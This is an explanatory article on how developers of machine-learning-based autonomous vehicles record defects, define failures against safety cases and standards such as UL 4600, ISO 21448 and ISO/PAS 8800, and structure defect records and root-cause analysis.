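# Recording Defects and Finding Root Causes in Autonomous Systems That Use Machine Learning

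## Autonomous systems, safety cases and the defect-tracking cycle

An autonomous system is a machine that acts in the physical world without a person controlling it from moment to moment, such as a driverless taxi, delivery drone, crewless ship or warehouse robot. All of these systems sometimes fail, meaning that they do not do what safe operation requires. For example, a taxi might drive over a crossing while someone is on it, or a drone might come down on a power line. A failure usually comes from a defect, which is a lasting flaw in the design, code, data, model, specification or procedures that can cause the same failure again. Defect tracking means recording failures, finding the defects that caused them, removing those defects and checking that they are gone.

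Engineers recorded defects and traced their root causes in rockets and aircraft long before driverless cars existed, and much of their method still applies. But part of a modern autonomous system's behaviour comes from training on data, so an investigator may find no faulty line of code. Developers of driverless vehicles also increasingly write a detailed argument, before deployment, that the vehicle is safe. A failure on the road can then show that a specific claim in that argument is false.

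### How an autonomous vehicle drives

Most driverless cars work in four steps that repeat many times a second: perceive, predict, plan and act. Suppose a woman is about to step off the kerb. Perception software takes data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) and produces a list of nearby objects, each with a type, position and speed. It lists the woman as a pedestrian, 30 metres ahead, walking towards the road. Prediction software estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds, often as several possible paths, each with its own probability. Planning software picks a route and speed that avoid the objects' predicted paths and comply with traffic law, and control software converts the plan into commands to the brakes, steering and motor. If the perception software misses the woman, the car will not brake or steer to avoid her, even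 if the rest of the software works correctly.

Perception is nearly always a learned component, meaning that its behaviour comes from training rather than rules written by a programmer. Nobody has managed to write rules that reliably pick out a pedestrian in a camera image. Developers instead adjust a neural network until its output agrees with the labels people have given to a very large set of images. Prediction is usually learned too. Planning varies, but many developers combine a learned model that proposes paths with hand-written rules that can veto them. Control mostly uses older engineering, with equations for how the vehicle moves. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) counts the tracking of pedestrians and surrounding traffic among the life-critical functions that rely on machine learning.

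In some recent systems, a single network learns the whole chain, taking in sensor data and putting out a path or driving commands. The developer trains it on recordings of human driving, in simulation, or both. The British company Wayve builds its driving software this way. Such a design may have no list of detected objects for an investigator to examine, although some developers have the network produce one as a by-product.

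### The safety case

Before a vehicle like this carries passengers, its developer needs to justify the belief that it is safe enough. Operators in dangerous industries once usually did this by meeting a list of requirements set by the regulator. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (Kelly, 2003) describes how this changed in Europe after accidents such as the Piper Alpha oil platform fire and the Clapham rail crash, both in Britain in 1988. In Kelly's account, the underlying problem was that designers and operators had failed to demonstrate that they had thought about safety systematically and thoroughly, even though standards existed and the companies were not ignorant of safety. The standards that followed required them to make the argument for safety themselves.

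A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The standard is acceptable safety because nobody can achieve absolute safety. The environment has to be specified because almost anything is dangerous in the wrong place. Kelly illustrates this by asking readers to argue that a house brick is safe. For a driverless car, the environment is its operational design domain, which means the places, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the car is meant to operate.

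A safety case needs claims (statements about the system that the developer wants to establish), evidence (test results, analyses, inspection records) and an argument that connects the two. People tend to neglect the argument. Kelly reviewed a number of safety cases and often found hundreds of pages of fault trees (diagrams of how component faults combine into an accident) with little explanation of how they related to the safety objectives.

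The standard remedy is to break the top claim into sub-claims, and those into further sub-claims, until each one is small enough for evidence to support it directly. Engineers often draw the result as a tree, in a notation that Kelly helped to popularise, Goal Structuring Notation. Here is a small invented example, for a car that drives at up to 50 km/h in one city and never in snow:

- Top claim: the vehicle yields to pedestrians at crossings.
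  - Sub-claim 1: it detects pedestrians near the road early enough to stop. Evidence: detection results on recordings that the developer kept out of training, with separate figures for distance, light and weather; track tests with moving dummies.
  - Sub-claim 2: it predicts correctly whether a pedestrian is going to cross. Evidence: a comparison of predicted paths with the paths that real pedestrians took; simulations in which pedestrians hesitate, run or turn back.
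  - Sub-claim 3: once the software commands a stop, the car stops short of the crossing. Evidence: braking tests on dry and wet roads; brake inspection records from the fleet.

The sub-claims depend on one another. "Early enough" in sub-claim 1 can be defined only once the stopping distance is known, which is *vt* + *v*²/2*a* for a speed *v*, a delay *t* before the brakes take effect and a deceleration *a*. At 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second), with a half-second delay and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, the car needs about 23 metres to stop. On a wet road, where it manages only 4 metres per second squared, it needs about 31. Reliable detection at 25 metres would therefore support sub-claim 1 on a dry road but not on a wet one, even if the rain didn't affect the cameras.

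This tree also has no sub-claim about planning, only about perceiving, predicting and acting. Suppose road works have moved a crossing, and the planning software, working from an old map, gives pedestrians no priority at the new spot. All three sub-claims can then be true while the top claim is false. Good evidence for every sub-claim does not establish the top claim if the top claim doesn't follow from them. This sort of gap is easy to miss until it causes a failure on the road.

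Even without such a hole, the argument would not be a proof. Wagner and Carlan describe safety arguments as usually inductive, meaning that true premises support the conclusion without guaranteeing it. An argument that was sound at launch can also fail later, even if the car hasn't changed, because changes in the streets can make its premises false.

In a real safety case, the yielding claim would sit some way down a much larger tree of claims. The top claim in Wagner and Carlan's template is that the automated driver is safe enough to operate in its operational design domain, and three broad claims support it. The first concerns the organisation, its safety management and its culture. The second, which the yielding claim would support, is that engineers designed and tested the system rigorously against the hazards they had identified. The third is that the organisation deals properly with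 hazards discovered in operation. Kelly notes that practitioners typically regard arguments from good process as weaker than arguments about the product itself, though process arguments add confidence when the two are combined.

### UL 4600

The main standard for the safety cases of autonomous products is UL 4600, an American industry standard that first appeared in 2020. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) announced the current edition, which added examples for driverless trucks. That edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), is dated 17 March 2023. The standard sets criteria for judging whether a safety case is complete and well formed, and gives long lists of things that a developer must consider, but it does not prescribe any particular technology. Developers must still address conditions that they leave out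 of the operational design domain. For example, under UL (2023), the developer of a vehicle that is not supposed to drive in snow must still argue that the vehicle can stop safely when snow falls without warning, and that this will happen rarely enough for the risk to be acceptable.

Conformance to UL 4600 gives the public limited information. Koopman (2021), a principal contributor to the standard, explains in *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* that the required independent assessor may work for the developer, and that the developer need not publish any of the safety case. The standard does not cover how well a human safety driver supervises a test vehicle.

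Regulations are also beginning to include safety cases. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles, and according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) they centre on a safety-case approach. The draft rules, on which the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, invited comments in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), already required manufacturers to submit a valid safety case.

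### The defect-tracking cycle

After a vehicle fails, the usual steps are to detect and record the failure, analyse it, correct the defect, verify the correction and update the safety case. For instance, the car in the example above might not slow for a man pushing a loaded shopping trolley over a crossing at dusk. He jumps back and nobody is hurt.

Someone first has to notice the event, and while a collision is hard to overlook, a near miss like this one may leave no trace unless a passenger complains or software flags it. The next step is to record the sensor data, the software version, the light, the road and what the car did. This should be done quickly because evidence is easily lost. *Failure Review Board Guidance Document* (Hecht, 2011), a guide for US space programmes, places early data collection before any change to the failed unit's configuration, including switching the power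 off or unplugging a connector. In a car, an overnight software update could destroy evidence in the same way.

Once investigators know what happened, they analyse why. The perception network may have classified the man and the trolley together as a stationary object, perhaps because the training data contained very few people pushing things. Investigators look for a root cause, one far enough back that correcting it should prevent a whole class of failures, though people dispute whether there is ever only one. Sending the fleet along another street is what Hecht's guide calls containment, an immediate step to limit further damage. A corrective action should address the root cause, in this case by collecting recordings of people with trolleys, prams and bicycles, retraining the network, and changing how the team checks its data for gaps.

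Engineers verify the correction by testing whether it worked. In spacecraft practice, according to JPL's *Problem/Failure Report Independent Review/Approval*, the item must pass the test it failed. That is a sensible minimum, but a weak one for a retrained network, which may have improved on that one scene and little else. If verification fails, the team returns to the analysis.

The last step is to return to the safety case. In the example, sub-claim 1 was false for people pushing large objects, and the evidence for it included too few of them to show this. The developer can add evidence from the retrained network or narrow the claim. Wagner and Carlan want developers to revise the safety case after every safety-relevant change. They tie its claims to safety performance indicators, which are measured quantities with thresholds. Crossing a threshold casts doubt on the corresponding claim.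 If what happens in operation contradicts the safety case, they want the developer to consider grounding the fleet while it finds the cause.

### Where the cycle came from

The steps from detection to verification come from defence and aerospace, where they are usually called a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system, or FRACAS. The US military's handbook on FRACAS, *MIL-HDBK-2155, Military Handbook* (1995), which replaced an earlier standard, gives its purpose as using failure data in a timely and disciplined way to prevent failures from recurring. The step of updating the safety case could be added only after industries began using safety cases.

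NASA's Apollo programme had a full defect-tracking cycle in the 1960s, though it took some years to get right. *Apollo Experience Report* (Adams, 1974) lists the ground rules. No flight was to leave with unresolved or unexplained problems. Engineers had to analyse every problem to establish its cause, so that they could either correct it or explain the risk of leaving it alone. Closing a problem required a documented correction, such as a change to a drawing or a procedure. A mission could still fly with a known fault if engineers understood it and could justify the risk to the board that cleared each mission.

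At first each contractor used its own procedures and logged failures on computer tapes, from which NASA staff received weekly printouts. The tapes were never up to date. By early 1967 it was clear that some failure reports were getting lost and managers did not know how many problems were open, because there was no central place for the reports. NASA and its contractors set up central offices that received every report, and later in 1967 the contractors stopped relying on the tapes for current information and began faxing reports. Reports of significant problems had to reach NASA within 24 hours.

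Independent review was part of the Apollo system, and data from a later mission give some indication of its value. According to JPL, reliability engineers on that mission changed the risk rating on 25 percent of the problem reports submitted by contractors. About a quarter of those changes, or 6 percent of all the reports, involved major issues. One mission is limited evidence, but it suggests that the people closest to a failure are not always the best judges of how serious it is.

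Hecht distinguishes two jobs that aerospace companies give to failure review boards, often under the same name. One is to gather statistics across many identical units, which suits high-volume production. The other is to manage the investigation of a single failure, which suits new designs and products built in small numbers. A fleet of driverless taxis needs both, because it has many similar cars and each major software release is in effect a new design that may fail in new ways.

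Apollo's early tracking system covered failures, and a dented tank or a contaminated part did not count as a failure. Contractors therefore handled such cases internally and did not report them to NASA, even when they were significant. According to Adams, NASA responded by changing "failure" to "problem" in the system's name and widening its scope to include unsatisfactory conditions.

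## What counts as a defect when behaviour is learned

Before a team can record a defect, it has to decide that there is one. For ordinary software this is fairly easy, at least in principle, because the program does something it shouldn't and a programmer can point to the line responsible. A network that detects pedestrians has no such line, and its developers expect it to miss a pedestrian now and then. They need some other way to tell a defect from the mistakes they expect.

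### Fault, error and failure

The usual vocabulary for defects comes from dependability engineering, the study of when people can justifiably trust a computer system. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines three linked terms. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is what somebody has judged or guessed to be the cause of the error.

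Suppose a programmer writes a stopping-distance function that uses the dry-road deceleration in all weathers. That is the fault, and it lies dormant until it rains. On the first wet day, the software calculates 23 metres instead of 31, and this wrong number is the error. If the car then stops with its bumper over the crossing, that is the failure. If a separate emergency-braking function activates early enough, the error does no harm. Avižienis and colleagues point out that many errors are never visible outside the system.

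A defect here is roughly a lasting fault that somebody could correct. A cosmic ray that flips a bit in memory counts as a fault in the 2004 taxonomy, but the defect would be the missing shielding.

Other documents define these terms differently. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) notes that the three terms lack consistent meanings across standards. It adopts definitions from a software vocabulary standard, in which an error can be a human action and a fault is the manifestation of an error in the software. Because the error comes before the fault in these definitions, two companies can use the same words in their defect reports and mistake each other's causes for effects.

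The 2004 definition of failure matters a great deal for learned components because it judges service against the system's purpose, which the written specification only describes. A system can therefore do exactly what its specification requires and still fail, in which case the fault is in the specification. Avižienis and colleagues accept that failures defined this way can be "subjective and disputable", and that people may recognise one only from its consequences.

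### A specification written as a rate

Nobody can write a full specification for a pedestrian detector. Burton (2022) argues in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* that listing the correct output for every possible input is infeasible for all but the most trivial uses of machine learning. The requirement "detect a pedestrian in the road" leaves open what counts as a pedestrian, how far away or hidden the person may be, and how many misses in a row the rest of the car can tolerate.

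What a developer can write is a kind of contract, with assumptions A about the inputs (say, that the lens is clean and the person is within 60 metres) and guarantees G about the outputs. In the strict form, G holds for every input that satisfies A. No real detector achieves that and no test could prove it, so Burton replaces it with a probability:

P(G holds, given that A holds) ≥ AC

AC is the acceptance criterion, the lowest tolerable probability that the system keeps its guarantees. The probability on the left weights each input by how often the car will encounter it in its operational design domain. Nobody knows those weights exactly, so in practice the developer measures the fraction of test inputs on which the guarantee failed, which treats all of them as equally likely. Burton accepts that any such figure only approximates the failure rate on the road.

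In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, written for the British standards body BSI, Hawkins (2025) works through the example of a component that detects stop signs. The analysis starts from a permissible number of missed signs per 1,000 miles and ends with the requirement that the network detect a stop sign on the car's path, in the correct location, in 95 percent of the frames in which one exists within 80 metres. A car at 50 km/h covers 80 metres in just under six seconds. At ten frames a second, the network gets about 58 frames and may miss the sign in about three of them.

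Missing 5 percent of detections is harmless if the misses are scattered across signs. But if a tester averages over all signs, a network that detects nineteen signs every time and never detects the twentieth also scores 95 percent. Hawkins has the system architect decide how many detections each sign needs, which would rule out such a network. Without a rule like this, a network could meet its written requirement while the car drove through one stop sign in twenty.

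When a requirement is stated as a rate, a single wrong output does not violate it. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) similarly argues that a learned component can have distinctive faults in the network's structure, the learning algorithm or the training set, but that these faults can only raise the component's error rate. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) also locates machine-learning bugs in the data, the learning program or the software framework, and defines a bug as any imperfection that makes existing conditions differ from required ones. This definition works as long as somebody has stated the required conditions properly.

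*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) observes that many experts would call misclassification a feature of machine learning, not a bug. It warns that presenting such errors as inevitable can make it harder to assign blame. Some errors are inevitable, but an accepted error rate doesn't show that any particular error was unavoidable.

### What the road-vehicle standards cover

ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for cars, covers malfunctions such as a broken sensor, a memory chip that corrupts a value, or a programmer's mistake. It assumes that a function is safe when it works as intended. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) uses potholes to show the limits of this assumption. Unless the system definition requires the car to adapt to bad road surfaces, an ISO 26262 analysis will not count hitting a pothole at full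 speed as a malfunction, and engineers will derive no safety requirement from it.

ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers the hazards that remain when nothing has malfunctioned. Its central term is "functional insufficiency", which takes two forms. An insufficiency of specification is a specification, possibly incomplete, that contributes to hazardous behaviour. In ISO's example, a car on cruise control follows the car in front too closely because the specification of the gap between them is incomplete. A performance insufficiency is a technical limitation that contributes to hazardous behaviour, such as a sensor's range being too short.

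An insufficiency leads to a hazardous reaction only when a specific condition of the scenario sets that reaction off. ISO calls this a triggering condition. In the standard's example, an emergency-braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The poor classification is the insufficiency, and the circumstances that made the sign look like a vehicle are the triggering condition.

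The chain runs closely parallel to the older one. Here are both, applied to the earlier example of the man with the shopping trolley:

| Dependability term | ISO 21448 term | The man with the trolley |
|---|---|---|
| Dormant fault | Functional insufficiency | The network is poor at recognising people who push large objects |
| Activation pattern | Triggering condition | A man pushes a loaded trolley over the crossing at dusk |
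| Error | Output insufficiency | The object list shows a stationary object and no pedestrian |
| Failure | Hazardous behaviour | The car does not slow down |

How to classify the third row depends on whether one is assessing the perception software or the whole vehicle. The wrong object list is already a failure of the perception software, but for the vehicle it is an internal error that the planner or a second sensor might still catch.

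The introduction to ISO 21448 acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could be considered systematic faults, which ISO 26262 already covers. The standard treats them separately because the remedies differ. Werling and colleagues describe the safety work behind a BMW system that drives the car in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. They dislike the split because keeping two sets of documents consistent takes effort, and a problem can end up being nobody's responsibility. They also find the term "safety of the intended functionality", the subject of ISO 21448, misleading, because a car that fails to detect a pedestrian is not doing what anyone intended.

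Their more serious complaint concerns ISO 26262, whose approach is to resolve every identified error. Their example is a requirement to detect pedestrians within 50 metres and locate them to within one metre. With enough testing, some case will always violate this requirement, so a team that must resolve every violation will never finish.

ISO/PAS 8800, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is meant to bring the two standards together for AI. It tailors ISO 26262 to malfunctions of an AI system, extends ISO 21448 to its insufficiencies, and adds a model of how errors in AI systems arise, with classes of root cause. It also covers AI outside the scope of ISO 21448, such as a network that tunes an engine. As Hawkins sets out, developers must list the AI system's known insufficiencies and the parts of the input space where they occur, and must tell the team responsible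 for the wider system if the requirements hold for only some inputs. This may be the standard's most useful provision for deciding what counts as a defect. An entry such as "misses 0.1 percent of pedestrians" would be inadequate if the developer knew which pedestrians were missed.

Werling and colleagues object that ISO/PAS 8800 starts from error rates for the AI component that someone must already have derived from an acceptable risk for the whole vehicle. They think the existing standards do not explain how to derive those rates for a car without an attentive driver.

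### Safety-related defects in United States law

In an enforcement bulletin on automated vehicles, NHTSA (2016) explains that a defect under the US vehicle Safety Act includes any defect in performance, construction, components or materials, and that the courts have read this to include design. Software, the data used to run it and later updates all count as vehicle equipment. The bulletin gives the agency's view of its powers and isn't a binding rule, but it rests on several decades of case law.

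NHTSA can establish a defect in two ways. If the cause is unknown, it can rely on the performance record alone. A 1975 decision about General Motors wheels held that a component is defective if it fails a significant number of times in normal operation, which includes reasonably foreseeable abuse by owners. "Significant" means more than trivial, and need not be a large percentage. Whether the number is significant depends on the failure rate, the rates of comparable components, the severity of the harm and the component's importance to safety. If the cause is known, NHTSA doesn't need a record of failures. In that case, the bulletin treats software as defective even if nothing has yet gone wrong on the road.

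To justify a recall, the defect must also pose an unreasonable risk. Usually this means that a non-negligible number of future crashes, injuries or deaths is likely. For sufficiently dangerous hazards, such as the engine fires in a 1977 case about carburettors, even an "exceedingly small" number is enough.

None of these cases involved a learned component, and their reasoning is awkward to apply to one. Comparison with similar vehicles is difficult when few exist. Under the known-cause route, if a developer's own tests show that a gap in the training data makes the detector miss a certain kind of pedestrian, the bulletin's reasoning suggests that a defect already exists and that the developer can't wait for someone to be hit before treating it as a defect.

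### Four hard cases

Suppose a developer has accepted one missed pedestrian per 1,000 encounters, and a car operating within that rate misses a woman and fails to yield. The event is a failure, but whether it reveals a defect depends on what we compare it with. A developer who reads the requirement literally will say it doesn't, because the detector has met it. Under ISO 21448 it does, because a limit on the car's capability contributed to hazardous behaviour, which is what a performance insufficiency means. The insufficiency remains even if the risk meets the acceptance criterion and is therefore tolerable.

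The ISO answer is better for defect tracking because it gives someone a reason to examine the scene. Koopman and Widen would go further, since they argue that an acceptably safe vehicle must satisfy several criteria at once, including that the computer driver does not behave negligently. On that view, a good average safety record does not excuse hitting someone whom any careful driver would have seen.

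It also matters which part of the system missed her. Werling and colleagues give an example with three sensors, in which the car brakes if at least two detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss zero, one and two times respectively. If their misses are independent, the estimated chance that at least two miss the same pedestrian is about 1.1 in 100,000. A miss by one sensor is then an error the system is designed to tolerate. Two sensors missing the same woman would be much more interesting, because it would cast doubt on the estimate's assumption of independence.

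Suppose a detector misses a person in 100 of 100,000 encounters, an overall rate of 0.1 percent. If all 100 misses occurred among 500 encounters with people in wheelchairs, the detector misses one wheelchair user in five and nobody else. This is a defect by almost any definition. The detector has a performance insufficiency, probably caused by a gap in the training data. If the requirement gave only the overall rate, the specification is defective too. Burton says a requirement can demand that errors be distributed equally across classes of input, and Koopman and Widen treat shifting risk onto vulnerable groups as a separate reason to find a vehicle unacceptable.

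Someone who judges safety by total harm alone would disagree, since the total has not changed. *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?* (Koopman, 2025) rejects that approach in general and treats safety as a set of constraints that a system must satisfy together.

Even people who accept this would find it hard to show that a detector meets the accepted rate. If the detector had missed none of those 500 wheelchair users, the developer could claim with 95 percent confidence only that the true miss rate was below about 0.6 percent, six times the accepted figure. Showing that it was below 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 encounters with wheelchair users without a miss, or about 600,000 encounters in total if the mix of people stayed the same.

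Specifications can also overlook wheelchair users, even when detection isn't the problem. Foretellix (2025), a company that sells testing tools for autonomous vehicles, describes a stationary delivery robot that blocked a woman in a wheelchair. The company calls this a "spec bug" because the robot behaved as specified but the specification was wrong.

A system can behave correctly outside its operational design domain and still cause harm. For example, snow falls without warning on a car whose domain excludes snow. The car stops in its lane, as its specification requires, and a van slides into it. The detector and brakes worked correctly, so any defect is in the specification of what the car should do when it leaves its domain. In this case there is a defect, because sudden snow is foreseeable in most cities that have winters. If a bridge had collapsed under the car instead, it would be hard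 to name anything the developer should correct.

The standards give little support to the argument that a developer's promises end at the limits of the domain. UL 4600 requires an argument about departures from the domain, and ISO 21448 treats leaving it as something that can require a response. Even when a driver switches the system on outside the domain given in the manual, which ISO 21448 classes as direct misuse, the developer has to analyse that misuse as a potential triggering condition if it is reasonably foreseeable. NHTSA similarly includes foreseeable abuse. ISO 21448 does exclude deliberate alterations to the system.

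A regulator can treat a lawful manoeuvre as a safety defect. Suppose a car brakes hard on fast roads whenever it sees something it can't identify, including plastic bags. This breaks no traffic law, and the drivers who hit the car from behind are legally at fault. The car can still have a defect under the Safety Act, even if the manufacturer shows that it drove legally and as designed, because the Act covers defects in performance that pose an unreasonable risk. If there are enough rear-end collisions, NHTSA can find a defect without explaining what in the software causes them.

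In engineering terms, the car's readiness to brake for plastic bags is a defect of the driving policy, the rules that define which actions are acceptable for the vehicle. ISO 21448 can cover this, since ISO lists behaviour that diverges from human expectations among the causes of hazards. An engineer working only from ISO 26262 would find nothing wrong. The manufacturer's one remaining good argument is that a car less ready to brake for plastic bags may also be less ready to brake for a child. It would have to show that the present balance is safer, and the braking being legal does not prove that.

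### One error or a pattern

If a defect is a lasting shortcoming, a single error is not itself a defect. People disagree about whether one error is enough to conclude that a defect exists and open a record for it.

People who think one failure is enough to show a defect can cite the 2004 taxonomy, in which every error has a fault behind it, or Apollo's rule that engineers must explain every problem before flight. The rates in Burton's and Hawkins's requirements, and the American courts' "significant number of failures", support waiting for a pattern. Learned components strengthen the case for waiting, because an engineer can infer very little about a rate from one miss. A detector with a true miss rate of one pedestrian in 1,000 has a 63 percent chance of missing at least one of the first 1,000 it encounters.

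The choice has an enormous effect on workload. Suppose a fleet meets 100,000 pedestrians a day and its cameras capture 50 frames of each. These figures are invented, but the proportions are plausible:

| What opens a record | Records per day |
|---|---|
| Every frame with a missed pedestrian (5 percent of frames) | 250,000 |
| Every pedestrian missed for too long (0.1 percent of encounters) | 100 |
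| Every case in which the car then fails to yield (1 in 50 of those) | 2 |
| Only an overall miss rate above the accepted 0.1 percent | 0 |

Nobody can investigate 250,000 records a day, and most of them would describe single frames that had no effect on the car. The last row shows a worse problem. If all 100 daily misses involve wheelchair users, the overall rate stays at the accepted level and nothing is entered in the tracking system. A pattern rule finds only the patterns someone thought to check for, and it can detect this one only if the records show who was using a wheelchair.

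Severity can partly settle which failures to count as defects. Avižienis and colleagues also say a dependability failure occurs when a system fails more often *or* more severely than is acceptable. One grave failure therefore meets the definition, while minor ones must accumulate to do so. American law treats the most dangerous hazards in much the same way. A team following this principle would open a record for each of the two daily failures to yield, and would group the other 98 misses by type of pedestrian, lighting and location before deciding how many defects they represent.

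## Recording defects during development

A failure during development is usually easier to study than one in service. The developer owns the test vehicle, knows what software it was running and can often recreate the scene. Engineers lose most of this advantage if they record too little at the time, because the software, the network and the map may all have changed within a few weeks.

### Where defects show up

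Code review catches ordinary programming mistakes, such as passing a distance in feet to a function that expects metres. Mistakes in the code that trains a network are harder to catch because testing gives the reviewer less help. *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (SCSC-153B), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional network, explains that incorrect code can appear to work because training is partly random and success is statistical (SCSC, 2022). For example, a programmer who scales the training images wrongly might get a network that finds 93 percent of pedestrians, and nobody would know that it could have found 96 percent.

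Data audits check for wrong labels, missing kinds of scene and errors inherited from third-party data. An audit of images for a British sign detector might find signs photographed in Germany, or very few pictures taken in heavy rain. Some labels are doubtful even when the labeller is careful. SCSC gives the example of a person walking next to a bicycle, whom one labeller may call a pedestrian and another a cyclist. If the labelling instructions don't specify which label to use, the defect is in the instructions, and correcting individual labels will not remove it.

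Simulation lets engineers test scenes that are too dangerous or too rare to test on real roads. *DriveFuzz* (2022) describes a tool that keeps altering simulated traffic scenes to find ones that a car handles badly. The tool found 17 bugs in Autoware, an open-source driving system, and 13 in Behavior Agent, a simpler driver supplied with the CARLA simulator. In one case, Autoware appeared to drive badly because CARLA did not properly apply Autoware's control commands to the simulated car. An engineer working from a record that named only the driving software would have looked for the fault in the wrong program.

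Track tests use real brakes, tyres and sensors, so they capture effects that simulators often leave out, such as stray lidar reflections. But testers can stage only the scenes they think of. Tests on public roads expose the car to scenes they didn't anticipate, with a safety driver at the wheel who takes over when the car seems about to make an error.

The same defect can appear in several of these places. If the training data contains too few people pushing shopping trolleys, that defect could show up as a low count in a data audit, a late stop in simulation and a takeover on the road. A tracking system therefore needs separate, linked entries for events and defects. Otherwise the team will count these three events as three defects and perhaps fix the problem in only one place.

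### What a record should contain

Suppose the man with the shopping trolley had met a test car, and the safety driver had braked. Here is an invented record of the event:

| Field | Entry | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Software build | Build 8.3.1 | An engineer can run exactly the same program |
| Model version | Pedestrian network 41 | The network can change while the code stays the same |
| Dataset version | Training set 12, label revision 7 | It shows what the network had learned from |
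| Map version | City map 112 | It helps separate a bad map from bad planning |
| Vehicle and sensors | Car 17, camera calibrated on 2 May | Other cars may not share the problem |
| Test setting | Public road with safety driver | A simulated test would need the simulator's version here |
| Conditions | Dusk, dry road, 38 km/h, man pushing a loaded trolley | Engineers can search for similar scenes |
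| Expected behaviour | Slow down and yield at the crossing | It states the standard that the car did not meet |
| Actual behaviour | Held its speed until the driver braked, 20 metres from the man | It keeps what happened apart from the explanation |
| Severity | No harm; death was a credible outcome | Luck should not decide the priority |
| Claim affected | The car detects pedestrians early enough to stop | Someone must check this part of the safety case |
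| Phase found | Road test | It shows which check caught the defect |
| Phase in which it arose | Not yet known | It will show which earlier checks missed the defect |

The record has four version numbers because a team can change the program, network, dataset and map independently. SCSC wants developers to put their data under configuration management (formal control of versions and changes), though it warns that the volume of training data and how fast it changes can strain the usual tools. It also wants them to keep the raw data. A team would need the originals to discover that a script had cropped the trolley out of half the training images.

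A defect record should identify the network in the form in which it ran, which the model version alone may not do. Developers often store a network's numbers at lower precision so that it fits on the car's computer, and this can change its output slightly.

"Failed to detect pedestrian" is a diagnosis, so it does not belong under actual behaviour. The network may have detected the man correctly while the prediction software predicted that he would wait. A later search for prediction failures would then miss this record.

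The last two fields are most useful when compared across many defects. Suppose a team has traced 60 defects to wrong labels, and its audits found 10 of them, simulation 15 and road tests 35. The audits missed 50 of the 60, so the team should review how it audits labels. The team can't calculate from these counts what share of all labelling defects its audits catch, because nobody knows how many remain undiscovered.

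The field for the phase in which a defect arose has to stay blank until someone has analysed the defect. If the form requires an entry on the first day, people will enter guesses. SCSC lists four places where errors in learned software can arise: the data, the way individual steps combine into an algorithm, a supporting library, and the environment in which the program runs. These are reasonable starting options for the field, although a team would have to add requirements and maps.

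### What SCSC, SACE and AMLAS require

SCSC's most practical suggestion is to treat discoveries during development and testing as "pseudo-incidents". The team imagines that each one happened in service and checks whether the records contain enough to analyse it. In the trolley case, an engineer who wasn't in the car would try to reconstruct the event from the record alone. If she has to ask the safety driver whether the headlights were on, the form needs another field. She may also need the network's internal state and any random choices the software made, which she can recover only if the car stored them. The exercise is an easy way to learn what the on-board recorders will need to capture in service.

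SCSC describes its objectives as better justified in theory than in practice and does not regard them as "proven through use". It has since issued a fourth version, *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024).

The University of York publishes two sets of guidance that cover records more formally. For whole systems, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) requires a verification log of what testers actually did, when they did it and who did it, along with any problems, how the team fixed them, and decisions made during testing. A separate plan sets out what the testers were supposed to do, so a reviewer who compares the two should be able to spot any test that someone dropped without saying so.

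The two-sentence requirement for the log leaves the choice of fields to the developer, so a team could comply with an entry such as "detector missed pedestrian; retrained network", which would be nearly useless a year later. SACE also covers only activities before deployment, so the developer has to arrange to get these records to the people who run the service.

AMLAS, York's companion guidance for learned components, requires developers to log how they produced the data and why they made each important choice about the model. These records later help an investigator work out whether a gap in the data was an oversight or a decision. The first version of AMLAS also has an erroneous behaviour log for wrong inputs to the network and wrong outputs from it. Developers write much of this log in advance, using test results to predict what kinds of error the network will make, so that the designers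 of the rest of the system can decide how to tolerate them. For instance, a detector may briefly lose a pedestrian who walks behind a parked van. Since people don't vanish, the system can keep treating her as present for a few frames.

This log lists kinds of error, so developers can check a defect record, which describes an event, against it. If the log already included the network missing people with trolleys, the system's way of handling that error was inadequate. If it didn't, the log was incomplete and may be missing other kinds of error too. A more recent description of AMLAS replaces this log with one for deployment assumptions, such as what sensors the car will have. That seems a loss for defect tracking, although developers could still keep both logs.

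### What studies of recorded bugs have found

Researchers usually cannot see a company's defect records, so they study open-source projects. Most later work on driving software builds on a study by Garcia and colleagues (2020), who examined 499 bugs in two driving systems, Autoware and Baidu's Apollo. They read through code changes by hand and sorted the bugs into 13 root causes, 20 symptoms and 18 affected components, according to *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022).

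For learned software, the equivalent is *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (2019), by Humbatova and colleagues. They analysed 1,059 items from the programming forum Stack Overflow and the code-hosting site GitHub, and interviewed 20 developers, according to *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024). They then surveyed another 21 developers to check the taxonomy, which has 92 types of fault in five broad categories. The online items alone had yielded a taxonomy of faults in using deep-learning libraries, and the team needed the interviews to expand it.

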